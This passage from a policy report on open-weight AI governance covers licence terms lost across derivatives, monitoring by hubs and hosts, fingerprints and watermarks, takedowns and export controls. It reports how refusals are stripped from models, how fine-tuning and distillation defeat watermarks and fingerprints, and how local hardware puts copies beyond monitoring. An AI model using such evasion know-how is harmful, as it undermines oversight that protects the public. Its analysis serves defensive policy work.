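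Companies present licence terms that restrict how a model is used as enforceable tools against misuse in policy debates, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) question whether these terms mean much in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They point out that California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. Even when the law requires a term, a developer may not be able to enforce it against someone who received the weights through a chain of other users.

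### Do the terms survive copying?

Redistributors often drop licence terms, even simple ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) traced 124,278 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. It examined the licence files in the 28,724 chains where every part had a permissive label.

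Of the 4,077 models in those chains, only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models with complete files, only 5.75% kept the notice. The sample excluded models with no likes and applications with no stars, so abandoned hobby projects do not explain the poor results.

This audit found that many people fail to copy even the short text that permissive licences require, so they are unlikely to reliably pass on several pages of restrictions. It covered only permissive licences, so it did not measure whether people pass on use bans.

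Restrictive licence terms are often lost or replaced when developers reuse a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of cases. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) mapped 908,449 models with declared parents or descendants and found that half of those made directly from Gemma had lost their licence information. It also found derivatives of Llama 3 that their makers had wrongly labelled as Apache 2.0.

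*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) measured the loss over several generations. The study, published in May, examined 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face and found that evidence of use restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps. A step might be a round of fine-tuning or a merger with another model. After n steps, the share of models that still show the restriction is roughly:

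share remaining = 0.5^(n / 1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of the descendants lacked sufficient evidence of the original restrictions.

These figures measure what people disclose, not their legal duties. If copyright applies, a restriction may still bind someone whose copy does not mention it. But that person has no warning, and a developer relying on contract law would find it very hard to show that they had agreed. Restrictions probably get lost more often than the studies suggest, because researchers can trace only models whose makers declare the parent model, and someone who wants to escape a restriction has good reason not to name it.

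Much of the loss probably comes from carelessness, so better tools could reduce it. Hugging Face already has a field for naming a model's parent, and the site could use it to show the parent's restrictions on every derivative. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display this kind of information automatically. It also advises rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or gated access, because a label alone does not enforce a licence.

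### A takedown based on a licence

Gorwa and Veale describe a case in which a use restriction was enforced out of court. A user had fine-tuned a model to imitate the singing voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The project it was based on had a custom licence that forbade political uses, and Hugging Face staff cited that licence when they approved the model's removal.

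The restriction worked here because the derivative was on a public site and its origin was known. Hugging Face did not have to decide whether copyright protects weights, and the original developer did not have to sue. A model hub can also remove files under its own rules, but a clear licence provides a specific reason it can give the uploader.

The case also shows how a broad restriction can suppress something fairly harmless. A singing imitation of a politician is much less dangerous than a cyberattack, and many people would call it satire. Gorwa and Veale also mention the licence for the Chinese model Baichuan 2, which forbids users to break Chinese law. If an intermediate tier required "use restrictions" without specifying them, developers could comply with terms like these that don't address the dangers that put the model in the tier.

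### What GLM-5.3's licence restricts

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but the model's licence does not ban hacking. The Italian technology company noze found in its close reading, *GLM-5.3*, that the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word. Users may run, change, fine-tune and sell the model. Z.ai had used the plain MIT licence for GLM-5.2 and earlier models.

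The one added condition applies to very large companies that sell access to the model. They need to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if:

- they run a "Model as a Service" business, which gives third parties inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data;
- they and their affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months.

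The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into specific features of their own products, or that only pass requests on to another host. In practice, it mainly affects the biggest cloud providers. A bank of any size, or a criminal group, can run GLM-5.3 internally without a review.

The licence lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review. Z.ai could use this power to check whether a host filters dangerous requests and investigates abuse, which would restore some of the controls it lost by publishing the weights. But the licence does not list those measures as requirements, and Z.ai could equally use the review to gain leverage over competitors that also sell access to its models. Brand and Lambert add that the English text does not define "affiliates", which leaves companies unsure whose revenue counts.

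The revenue threshold is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. The largest cloud companies generally have experienced security teams and a reputation to protect, while a small host that does few checks on its customers can sell the same model without a review. If the largest providers refuse to let a competitor inspect them, some of their customers may move to hosts that do less to prevent abuse.

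Many users can avoid the condition by choosing another model in the family. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the main model. GLM-5.2 also remains available under MIT. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick, reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. A large cloud company with enough skill could therefore train GLM-5.2 further and might get similar results without Z.ai's approval.

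### DeepSeek's licence and its list of harms

DeepSeek's December policy appears to promise stronger terms than its usual licence contains. According to 程, the policy states that DeepSeek's licence agreements and acceptable-use terms cover all four of its risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which contains no restrictions in any of these areas.

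DeepSeek could reconcile the two, for example, by applying the acceptable-use terms only to customers of its hosted service or by writing a new licence for models in its higher tiers. Its V3 model originally had a custom licence, which DeepSeek replaced with MIT at the time of R1. If it instead keeps MIT and publishes the bans in a separate document, it will have the same problem as Alibaba, because the licence will already allow users to do what the document forbids.

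The policy requires each model's documentation to state the licence terms, so the next release should show which approach DeepSeek has chosen. Until then, an assessor should not count the acceptable-use terms as a safeguard for the downloaded weights.

### What a licence can add to an intermediate tier

A licence is most useful in an intermediate tier when it imposes duties on identifiable companies. The developer could require every inference host above a modest size to filter requests in the model's dangerous areas, keep a contact for abuse reports, and stop offering the model if the developer finds a serious problem. There are far fewer hosts than users, and a host can't easily hide that it runs a model it advertises. Z.ai's clause could be a starting point if it listed the measures and also covered smaller hosts.

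Before publishing the weights, the developer could ask hosts to sign these terms in return for early technical support or permission to use the model's name. A signed agreement would avoid most of the doubt over copyright. A host that had not signed could still download the model later, but customers and model hubs could see which hosts had accepted the duties.

For everyone else, the licence could ban a few uses that match the tier's red lines, with an exemption for authorised security testing and defensive research. The bans should be in the licence itself, and redistributors should have to repeat them. The label on the model hub should also list them so that an automated check can spot derivatives that omit them. The bans would give hubs grounds to remove a model that someone openly advertises for attacks, and would tell honest users which uses are prohibited.

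With use restrictions in its licence, a model would no longer be open source under the standard definition, and some companies and researchers would choose a different model. A tier should therefore require restrictions only in the risk area that raised concern. If a model is in the tier because of biological risks, its licence doesn't need a general ban on political content or on competing with the developer.

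The developer also has to choose the licence terms before publication. If it releases a model under the MIT licence and later decides the model belongs in a higher tier, it can put new conditions on the next version, but people who already have the old one can keep using and sharing it under the old terms.

A licence also should not count as reducing the model's residual risk from determined attackers. If worst-case testing shows that a fine-tuned copy could help a small group attack a hospital, banning such attacks in the licence does not change that result, because the group would ignore the ban. Weights that are too risky to publish under the MIT licence are therefore still too risky to publish under a licence that forbids the attack.

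## Who can monitor a model after download, and what can they see?

A developer that forbids hacking in its licence can enforce that ban only if it finds out that somebody is using the model to hack. No single organisation can see both who has a copy of a downloaded model and what they do with it. The model hub counts downloads and an inference host receives prompts, but nobody can see what people do with the model on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute describes such copies as "beyond monitoring". The extent of monitoring therefore depends on how many people use the model through a company that could monitor them, and on whether that company does.

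### From the developer to the user

The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* lists 442,064 downloads. This doesn't measure the number of users, because one person may download the files several times, and a company can download them once and serve thousands of customers.

OrcaRouter, an inference host, made compressed versions of the model on the day the weights came out. Its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3-MLX*, lists the original as the base model and shows 117 downloads in the past month. Anyone can trace this derivative because OrcaRouter filled in the base model field, but another uploader could leave that field blank or share the files privately.

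| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its own service, public download counts, and whatever others report | Who has copies and what they do with them |
| Model hub | Downloads, uploaders' accounts, the uploaded files and any declared parent model | Prompts, unless the hub also runs the model; copies shared elsewhere |
| Modifier | Its own training data and test results | What later users do with the modified model |
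| Inference host | Account and payment details, prompts, answers and volume of use | What customers do with the answers, or on other services |
| Company that rents out hardware | Account and payment details and hours of use | Usually, which model the customer runs and the prompts |
| User with a private machine | Everything they do themselves | What anyone else does with the model |

### What model hubs can scan, gate and remove

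Hugging Face had no content policy for harmful models in 2022, when it first needed one. That year, the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for hate speech. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face's hub. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, first suggested keeping the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff eventually blocked all access to it.

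Hubs can also gate downloads, though on Hugging Face the uploader usually decides whether to. The hub scans files for malware, but these scans don't show whether somebody has removed a model's refusals, because the altered model is still an ordinary set of weights with slightly different values. To find out, the hub has to run the model or rely on the uploader's description. Casper and colleagues note that hubs struggle to identify and remove models that break the hubs' rules.

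Many uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's refusals, so a search can give a rough count of these models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after someone released a program that automated the removal of refusals.

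At least 1,055 accounts had published models from which they had removed refusals, but only 24% of those accounts had also published compressed copies. Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. A hub could therefore slow the spread of these models more by dealing with a few large repackagers than by pursuing a thousand small producers.

The effect might not last, because compression is easy to automate and other accounts could take over. One of the three large accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackaged models, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of them are still circulating.

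These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody measured how often it was wrong. The search also left out ModelScope, the main Chinese hub, and every private copy. More importantly, 41% of the models had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so they can run on a laptop and are far less capable than frontier models. The study is good evidence that people will strip the safeguards from almost any popular model and that others will spread the result, but it does not show that thousands of dangerous models are in circulation.

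10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. The same AI classifier labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest ambiguous. Of all the applications, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that installs models from its own library with a single command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. An intermediate tier whose requirements covered only Hugging Face would miss the more common route.

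Each derivative also makes the developer's safety tests less informative. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody has to evaluate a derivative before people use it, and that accountability weakens each time someone modifies and re-uploads it. A hub could run a short set of tests on derivatives of models in an intermediate tier, starting with the most popular. These tests would help most in biology, where refusals can hide much of a model's knowledge. They would help much less with hacking by GLM-5.3, since the original model refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks.

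### How much hardware GLM-5.3 needs

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, which gives inference hosts much of their importance. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which Z.ai published at about eight bits, or one byte, each, for a total of about 753 GB. A common type of AI accelerator has 80 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone takes ten of them, and the text being processed needs additional memory.

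Someone with no particular reason to hide will usually use a host instead of renting hardware, because the host costs less. If each accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour, ten cost $25 an hour, or about $18,000 a month running continuously. orcarouter offers the same model for $1.26 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. A job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost about $21, less than one hour's rent for the hardware. Hosts can charge so little because each machine serves many customers at once.

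Compression, which stores each parameter less precisely, weakens this incentive. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, published several compressed versions of the model. Its guide, *GLM-5.3*, reports how closely they follow the original. Another Unsloth guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, covers the smaller model in the family.

| Version | Size of weights | Bits per parameter | 80 GB accelerators for the weights | How often its top choice of next token matches the uncompressed model's |
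|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, as published | 756 GB | 8.0 | 10 | – |
| GLM-5.3, moderate compression | 467 GB | 5.0 | 6 | 94.3% |
| GLM-5.3, strongest compression | 217 GB | 2.3 | 3 | 72.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, strongest compression | 93 GB | 2.3 | 2 | About 71% |

At the strongest compression, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up 217 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter. A slightly larger 239 GB version runs on a desktop Mac with 256 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it can run at a tolerable speed on memory much slower than an accelerator's. The compressed Flash model needs 102 GB.

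The smallest compressed versions lose a good deal of quality. The 217 GB version's first choice of token differs from the original model's more than a quarter of the time. Many of those differences are harmless because another word would do as well, but a long attack requires thousands of choices in a row, and a few bad ones can ruin it. The share of matching tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much hacking ability remains, and a tester should run the hacking benchmarks on the compressed copies too.

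The moderate version is the more serious problem for monitoring. It stays close to the original and needs only six accelerators, and orcarouter reports that a 512 GB desktop has just enough memory for a version of similar size. A group that can afford such a machine doesn't need a host. Neither does one that rents ten accelerators for a weekend, which would cost about $1,200 at the price assumed above. The rental company would have payment details but normally wouldn't see the prompts.

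### What inference hosts check today

A host is best placed to notice misuse after publication, because it receives prompts in readable form and can link them to an account and a payment. Like a developer that keeps its weights private, it can filter requests, limit their number and ban customers. It can also apply know-your-customer checks, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes as gathering information about users to monitor use and grant access selectively.

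Hosts vary in what they require to open an account, but an email address and a payment card are often enough. Some hosts also promise not to store prompts. This appeals to businesses with confidential data, but it leaves little evidence to examine if an attack is discovered later. A host can still screen each request as it arrives and keep only those that its filter flags.

Other hosts sell access to models whose safeguards have been removed. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai paid for a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. Venice.ai also sells access to a similarly modified version of GLM 4.7 Flash, an earlier Z.ai model. People have many lawful reasons to want such a service, including writing fiction and doing security research. But a tier could not rely on such a company to restore a model's missing safeguards, because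 its customers pay to avoid them.

Attackers sometimes use hosted copies of open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the commands the model returned. Each request passed through a company that could have inspected it. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, no outside company would have received the prompts.

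In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. The proposal was aimed at companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. A host that sells only a model's answers might have fallen outside the rule, even though it can see far more of what its customers are doing. OpenAI's October 2026 proposal that governments make hosts secure the systems they control comes closer to addressing this gap.

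If only a few well-known hosts check identities, determined attackers will use the others, which is a reason for common standards. Imperfect checks still have some value, because an attacker who has to find an obscure host or set up a rented server needs more time and skill, and may make mistakes that reveal who they are. Hosts could also vary the checks according to what the customer wants to do. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets doesn't need to show a passport, but hosts could reasonably require a customer who wants unfiltered help with exploit development to identify their employer and the systems they have permission to test.

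### Recognising a model and its descendants

Tracing is narrower than monitoring because it only identifies which model someone is using or where a model came from. The simplest tracing tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a hub can recognise an exact copy instantly. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't identify compressed or fine-tuned versions.

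A weight fingerprint is meant to survive such changes. In one approach, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a host's service gives the same answer, it is probably running that model or one derived from it, and the developer can check this without seeing the host's files. In another, the developer adds a pattern of tiny changes across the weights and later looks for the pattern in a suspect copy. Casper and colleagues report that some methods resist removal well, but that attackers can defeat them by combining several kinds of modification. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, can also defeat them.

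A fingerprint can identify an individual copy as well as a model. During a staged release, a developer could give each approved laboratory a slightly different version and so trace a leaked file to the laboratory that received it. The fingerprint would not show whether someone there leaked the file or a thief stole it. After public release, everyone has the same files, so a fingerprint can no longer distinguish one recipient's copy from another's.

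Ancestry inference needs no preparation by the developer. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so two models with a common ancestor remain far more alike than two trained separately. A statistical test estimates how likely the similarity would be if the models were unrelated. Casper and colleagues cite methods that compare pairs of models in this way, and one that reconstructs a family tree from the weights alone. These methods could expose a derivative whose maker had hidden its parent and help a developer show that its licence applied.

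The methods are less developed for models with several parents, such as merges, and for deliberately disguised models. They also require the suspect model's weights, which a hub has but a developer examining someone else's hosted service does not. Newer methods that compare only the models' answers may help such a developer.

Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping every relationship between models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. An intermediate tier needs far fewer. If it listed ten models and people uploaded 3,000 new ones a day, the hub would make at most 30,000 comparisons a day, and it could skip uploads that were plainly too small or had a different structure.

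### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark links a piece of text to the model that wrote it. In the most common type, a secret key marks a share of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is how many are green, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. If γ is 0.25, a 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens by chance. If it contains 80, z is about 4.9, which would happen by chance in about two of every million texts.

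Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that chooses tokens and can leave out the watermarking step. The developer therefore has to train the model to produce watermarked text by itself. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such watermarks survive common modifications to Llama 2 7B. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught when it was set to flag 5% of ordinary texts by mistake. One watermark used green tokens. For the other, GaussMark, the developer adds secret random noise to some of the weights and checks whether a text fits that noise.

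| Modification | Green tokens | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of the same | 22% | 29% |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts, but the pattern is clear. Compression barely harms the watermark, while ordinary fine-tuning ruins it even when nobody is trying to remove it.

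Merging has become less of a problem since then. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulated merging a model with its unmarked original during training, so that the merged model would still carry the watermark. With one merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Fine-tuning still made the watermark much harder to detect. At a stricter setting that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% for text on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to 28–40% for text on other subjects.

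Even if a watermark is perfectly preserved, using it to search for rare texts can produce mostly false matches. If 1,000 of a million online posts came from a marked model, a detector that catches 98% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 980 posts from the model and almost 10,000 that it never wrote. An investigator would need longer texts or a stricter threshold before accusing anyone. Watermarks are more useful for checking whether a large set of suspicious posts came from the same model.

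Watermarks and fingerprints are little use for the most dangerous outputs. Instructions for an attack on a laboratory or a power station stay on the attacker's computer, where monitors can't see them, whereas propaganda has to appear in public to work. Neither method identifies the person who used the model, since thousands of people may have the same one.

Developers have shown little interest in any of these tools. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and several image and video models. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can evade the tools with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints, which help investigators even though some criminals wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt the tools.

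### Indirect signs of misuse

Nobody can observe private copies, so a developer has to infer part of what happens from other evidence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, describes how hard monitoring is even for companies that run their own systems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report covers monitoring of individual systems and excludes the spread of models, so open-weight developers face further difficulties that it does not address.

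Developers learn how others use their models only if the companies deploying them monitor that use and pass the information back. There is no central body to receive reports of AI incidents and no clear definition of what counts as one. Existing databases each apply their own criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic events over common ones such as small frauds.

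Tse and colleagues suggest that abuse of hosted models gives some warning of how people may be misusing private copies. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A polished attack that suddenly appears on a closed service could therefore be a sign that someone developed it on a downloaded model.

Security firms that examine attacks and follow criminal groups provide another kind of evidence, called threat intelligence. When malware like LameHug contacts a host, investigators can trace the host's address and sometimes an account key in its code, but malware written with a private model leaves no such trail. Public tools are also easy to find. 10a Labs identified 110 applications that mentioned connecting stripped models to the messaging service Telegram, but its methods would not find a careful group that shared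 nothing.

All these sources reveal more about careless users than careful ones, but a confirmed case can still show that a risk is real, and several similar cases can justify a warning.

### How much monitoring is too much?

Wider monitoring would conflict with one of the main reasons for publishing weights, which is to let people keep their data private. A developer could publish software that reported prompts from private computers, but anyone with the weights could run the model with different software. Criminals would do so, leaving the developer to monitor mostly honest users. An intermediate tier should therefore not require developers to monitor private computers.

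Monitoring by hosts is easier to justify, because customers already send their prompts to the host's computers and the monitoring could stop a real attack. But prompts can contain medical details or trade secrets, and Rao and colleagues note that it may be illegal for companies to share activity logs without the consent of the people in them. Even without names, the times and details of a person's activity can identify them. Strict identity checks could also exclude journalists and dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

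Hosts can reduce these drawbacks by screening only for the risks that put a model in the tier and deleting everything the filter does not flag. They could send the developer monthly totals, such as the number of blocked requests for help with malware, without the prompts. Totals can omit important details, so a host should be able to share a flagged case with a security team when it points to a serious attack.

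*Beyond the Binary* argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. This is a good reason to prepare hubs and hosts before a dangerous model is released, but it doesn't justify identity checks for models far from the frontier. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. For those users, a filter that a host or local program turns on by default may do more good than surveillance.

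### What to ask of developers, hubs and hosts

A tier could require a developer to make its release traceable. Before release, the developer would register the hashes of its files and add a fingerprint to the model, then publish how well the fingerprint survived compression, fine-tuning and merging. An independent organisation could hold the secret needed to check the fingerprint, so hubs and investigators would not have to rely on the developer's word. A text watermark makes sense mainly for models whose main risk is manipulation, and only if it survives more fine-tuning than current watermarks do.

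The developer can also run a reporting channel, with a named contact who accepts reports from hosts, researchers and victims in any country. The developer should specify which events to report, because Rao and colleagues found little agreement on what counts as an incident. If it published the number of reports and what it did about them, outsiders could judge whether anyone uses the channel.

Only hubs can check new uploads against the models they list, correct a listing that names the wrong parent model or none, or restrict access to a derivative when its maker doesn't want to, and only hosts can trace a dangerous series of prompts to a customer. A developer can't do this work itself, but before it publishes the weights it can ask hubs and hosts to commit to it in writing.

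## What can be done if a released model proves more dangerous than expected?

Hubs and hosts that have promised to help will eventually have to deal with a model that belongs in a higher risk tier than the one it was released in. How much they can do depends on why the rating rose and who already has the weights.

### How a published model's rating rises

Sometimes a model's dangerous capabilities come to light only when someone tests it after release. Z.ai reported no results on hacking benchmarks when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI then ran its own tests and found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. By then, people had already been downloading a model that was strong at hacking.

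Better tools can also raise a model's risk rating. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source program for automated break-in tests, powered by a DeepSeek model. A developer that tests a model without such a program can badly underestimate how dangerous the model is.

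Further training has produced the largest measured rise. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, and Z.ai's figures in the *GLM-5.3* model card show how much the two differ.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 |

The two releases were only 62 days apart. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai scaled up its existing training recipe and used a separate grading agent that first checked that each task was solvable. The agent's verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

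Outsiders had the same starting weights as Z.ai but not its recipe, practice tasks or computers, so the jump is weak evidence that a criminal group could have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 that summer. There is good evidence, though, that GLM-5.2's own scores were a poor guide to how capable further training could make it, and the same may be true of other public models. For example, nobody outside Moonshot AI knows what similar training would do to Kimi K3.

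A model's rating should probably rise when someone with its weights could plausibly reach the more dangerous level at a cost that real attackers can afford. By that standard, a published method for improving the model matters more than an improvement that one company achieved in private, and a finished model matters more still. Re-rating GLM-5.2 would have achieved very little once Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, since anyone who wanted the stronger model could download it.

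### Taking the files down

The obvious first response is to withdraw the model, but that doesn't remove copies other people already have. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, was released in 2022, and people later discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The company Runway deleted the main copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. Other users re-uploaded copies there, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that the model still circulated widely.

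Faster removal by the hub would help only somewhat. People had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times within five days of its publication. The hub would also have to find and remove modified versions of the model, of which its Hugging Face page now lists 37 compressed and three fine-tuned, and ModelScope and other sites would have to do the same.

Taking down a released model mostly affects people who don't have a copy yet. It stops some casual misuse, particularly if hosts remove the model on the same day, because a person who has to search for an unofficial copy and rent hardware may give up.

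Removal also disrupts lawful users, because software that fetches the model automatically may stop working and researchers studying the danger lose their usual source. A hub could reduce this damage by keeping a gated copy for researchers and defenders. The case for removing image generators that produce abuse material is strong even if copies survive, because each new user can create more victims. The benefits and harms of removal are more evenly balanced for a hacking model that defenders also rely on.

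### Safer versions, warnings and the next release

A developer can publish a corrected model, but users can keep using the old one. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5.

Businesses can be slow to switch models for more legitimate reasons. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the American delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

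The surest way to get people to switch to a new version is to make it better at their work, but a better model is often more dangerous. GLM-5.3 gave programmers a good reason to leave GLM-5.2, but it was also much better at hacking. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, which could give careful companies a safer model to switch to but would not persuade an attacker to give up a model that works.

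Warnings are easier to issue, but they help only if they reach the right people. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had paid them nothing, so those developers would not find either company on a customer list. The committees add that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a company may ignore a warning because it does not know it is running the model.

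The content of the warning should determine who hears it first. If a model tends to ignore instructions or delete files, the developer should tell everyone at once, because attackers gain nothing from the warning. If somebody has found a way to make the model far better at breaking into networks, a public notice would also alert attackers to the method. The developer could first tell hosts, national cyber agencies and the owners of likely targets, then publish a general warning that leaves out the method.

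The developer has full control over only one response, which is to set a higher bar for its next release. Suppose Z.ai had measured GLM-5.2 at 24.4 on ExploitBench and allowed 30 points for later improvements. It would have treated the model as if it scored 54.4, the score GLM-5.3 later reached. Nobody could have justified that exact allowance in June, but Z.ai now has a measured gain to start from. The next gain may be larger or smaller, so the allowance should be a range.

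### Duties on people who change or host the model

European law can transfer some responsibility from a model's developer to whoever modifies it. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider", with duties of its own, when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The difficulty is the test for a significant change. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. For a model at the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

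Removing safeguards takes far less computing. The House committees put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. If an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second, $5,000 buys about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the European figure. The guideline would therefore apply to a company that rebuilt much of the model but not to a hobbyist who removed its refusals. A test based on what the modified model can do would reflect the danger better, though someone would have to run it.

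Even a perfect definition would have little effect on an anonymous uploader. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The European rule is most useful for established companies that sell adapted models, because regulators can find them and they have something to lose.

Hosts are easier to find than people who modify the model, and they can act on a new rating the same day. A law could require hosts to filter the newly discovered kind of misuse, or stop selling access, within a few days of a notice from a competent authority. The law would need to let hosts appeal, because a mistaken notice could shut down a service that thousands of businesses use. It would also need to cover modified versions, or a host could comply by switching to a slightly different version of the same model.

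China has taken a softer approach. On 14 September, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a third version of its safety framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them. This division suits open weights, because a different party may do each job. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that developers and open-source communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security obligations.

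The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), thinks regulators can still use it to judge companies, and that following it may win customers' trust. The same interview describes the framework's rules for downloading and using open-source models as explicit prohibitions. These rules could influence a Chinese bank or hosting company, but a foreign criminal doesn't need customers' trust or have to worry about Chinese regulators.

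### Where export controls still work

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time and disabled both models worldwide. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes as novel the claim that providing access to a model counts as an export.

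The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled the weights. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence the next day and advertised access without borders. An identical order to Z.ai a week later would not have recalled the released weights, even if the Commerce Department had authority over a Chinese company's releases.

American rules have generally not restricted published weights. A January 2025 regulation would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department responsible as reasoning that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The article adds that American courts treat computer code as protected speech, which makes it hard for the government to forbid publication in advance. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*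 (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that the government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August.

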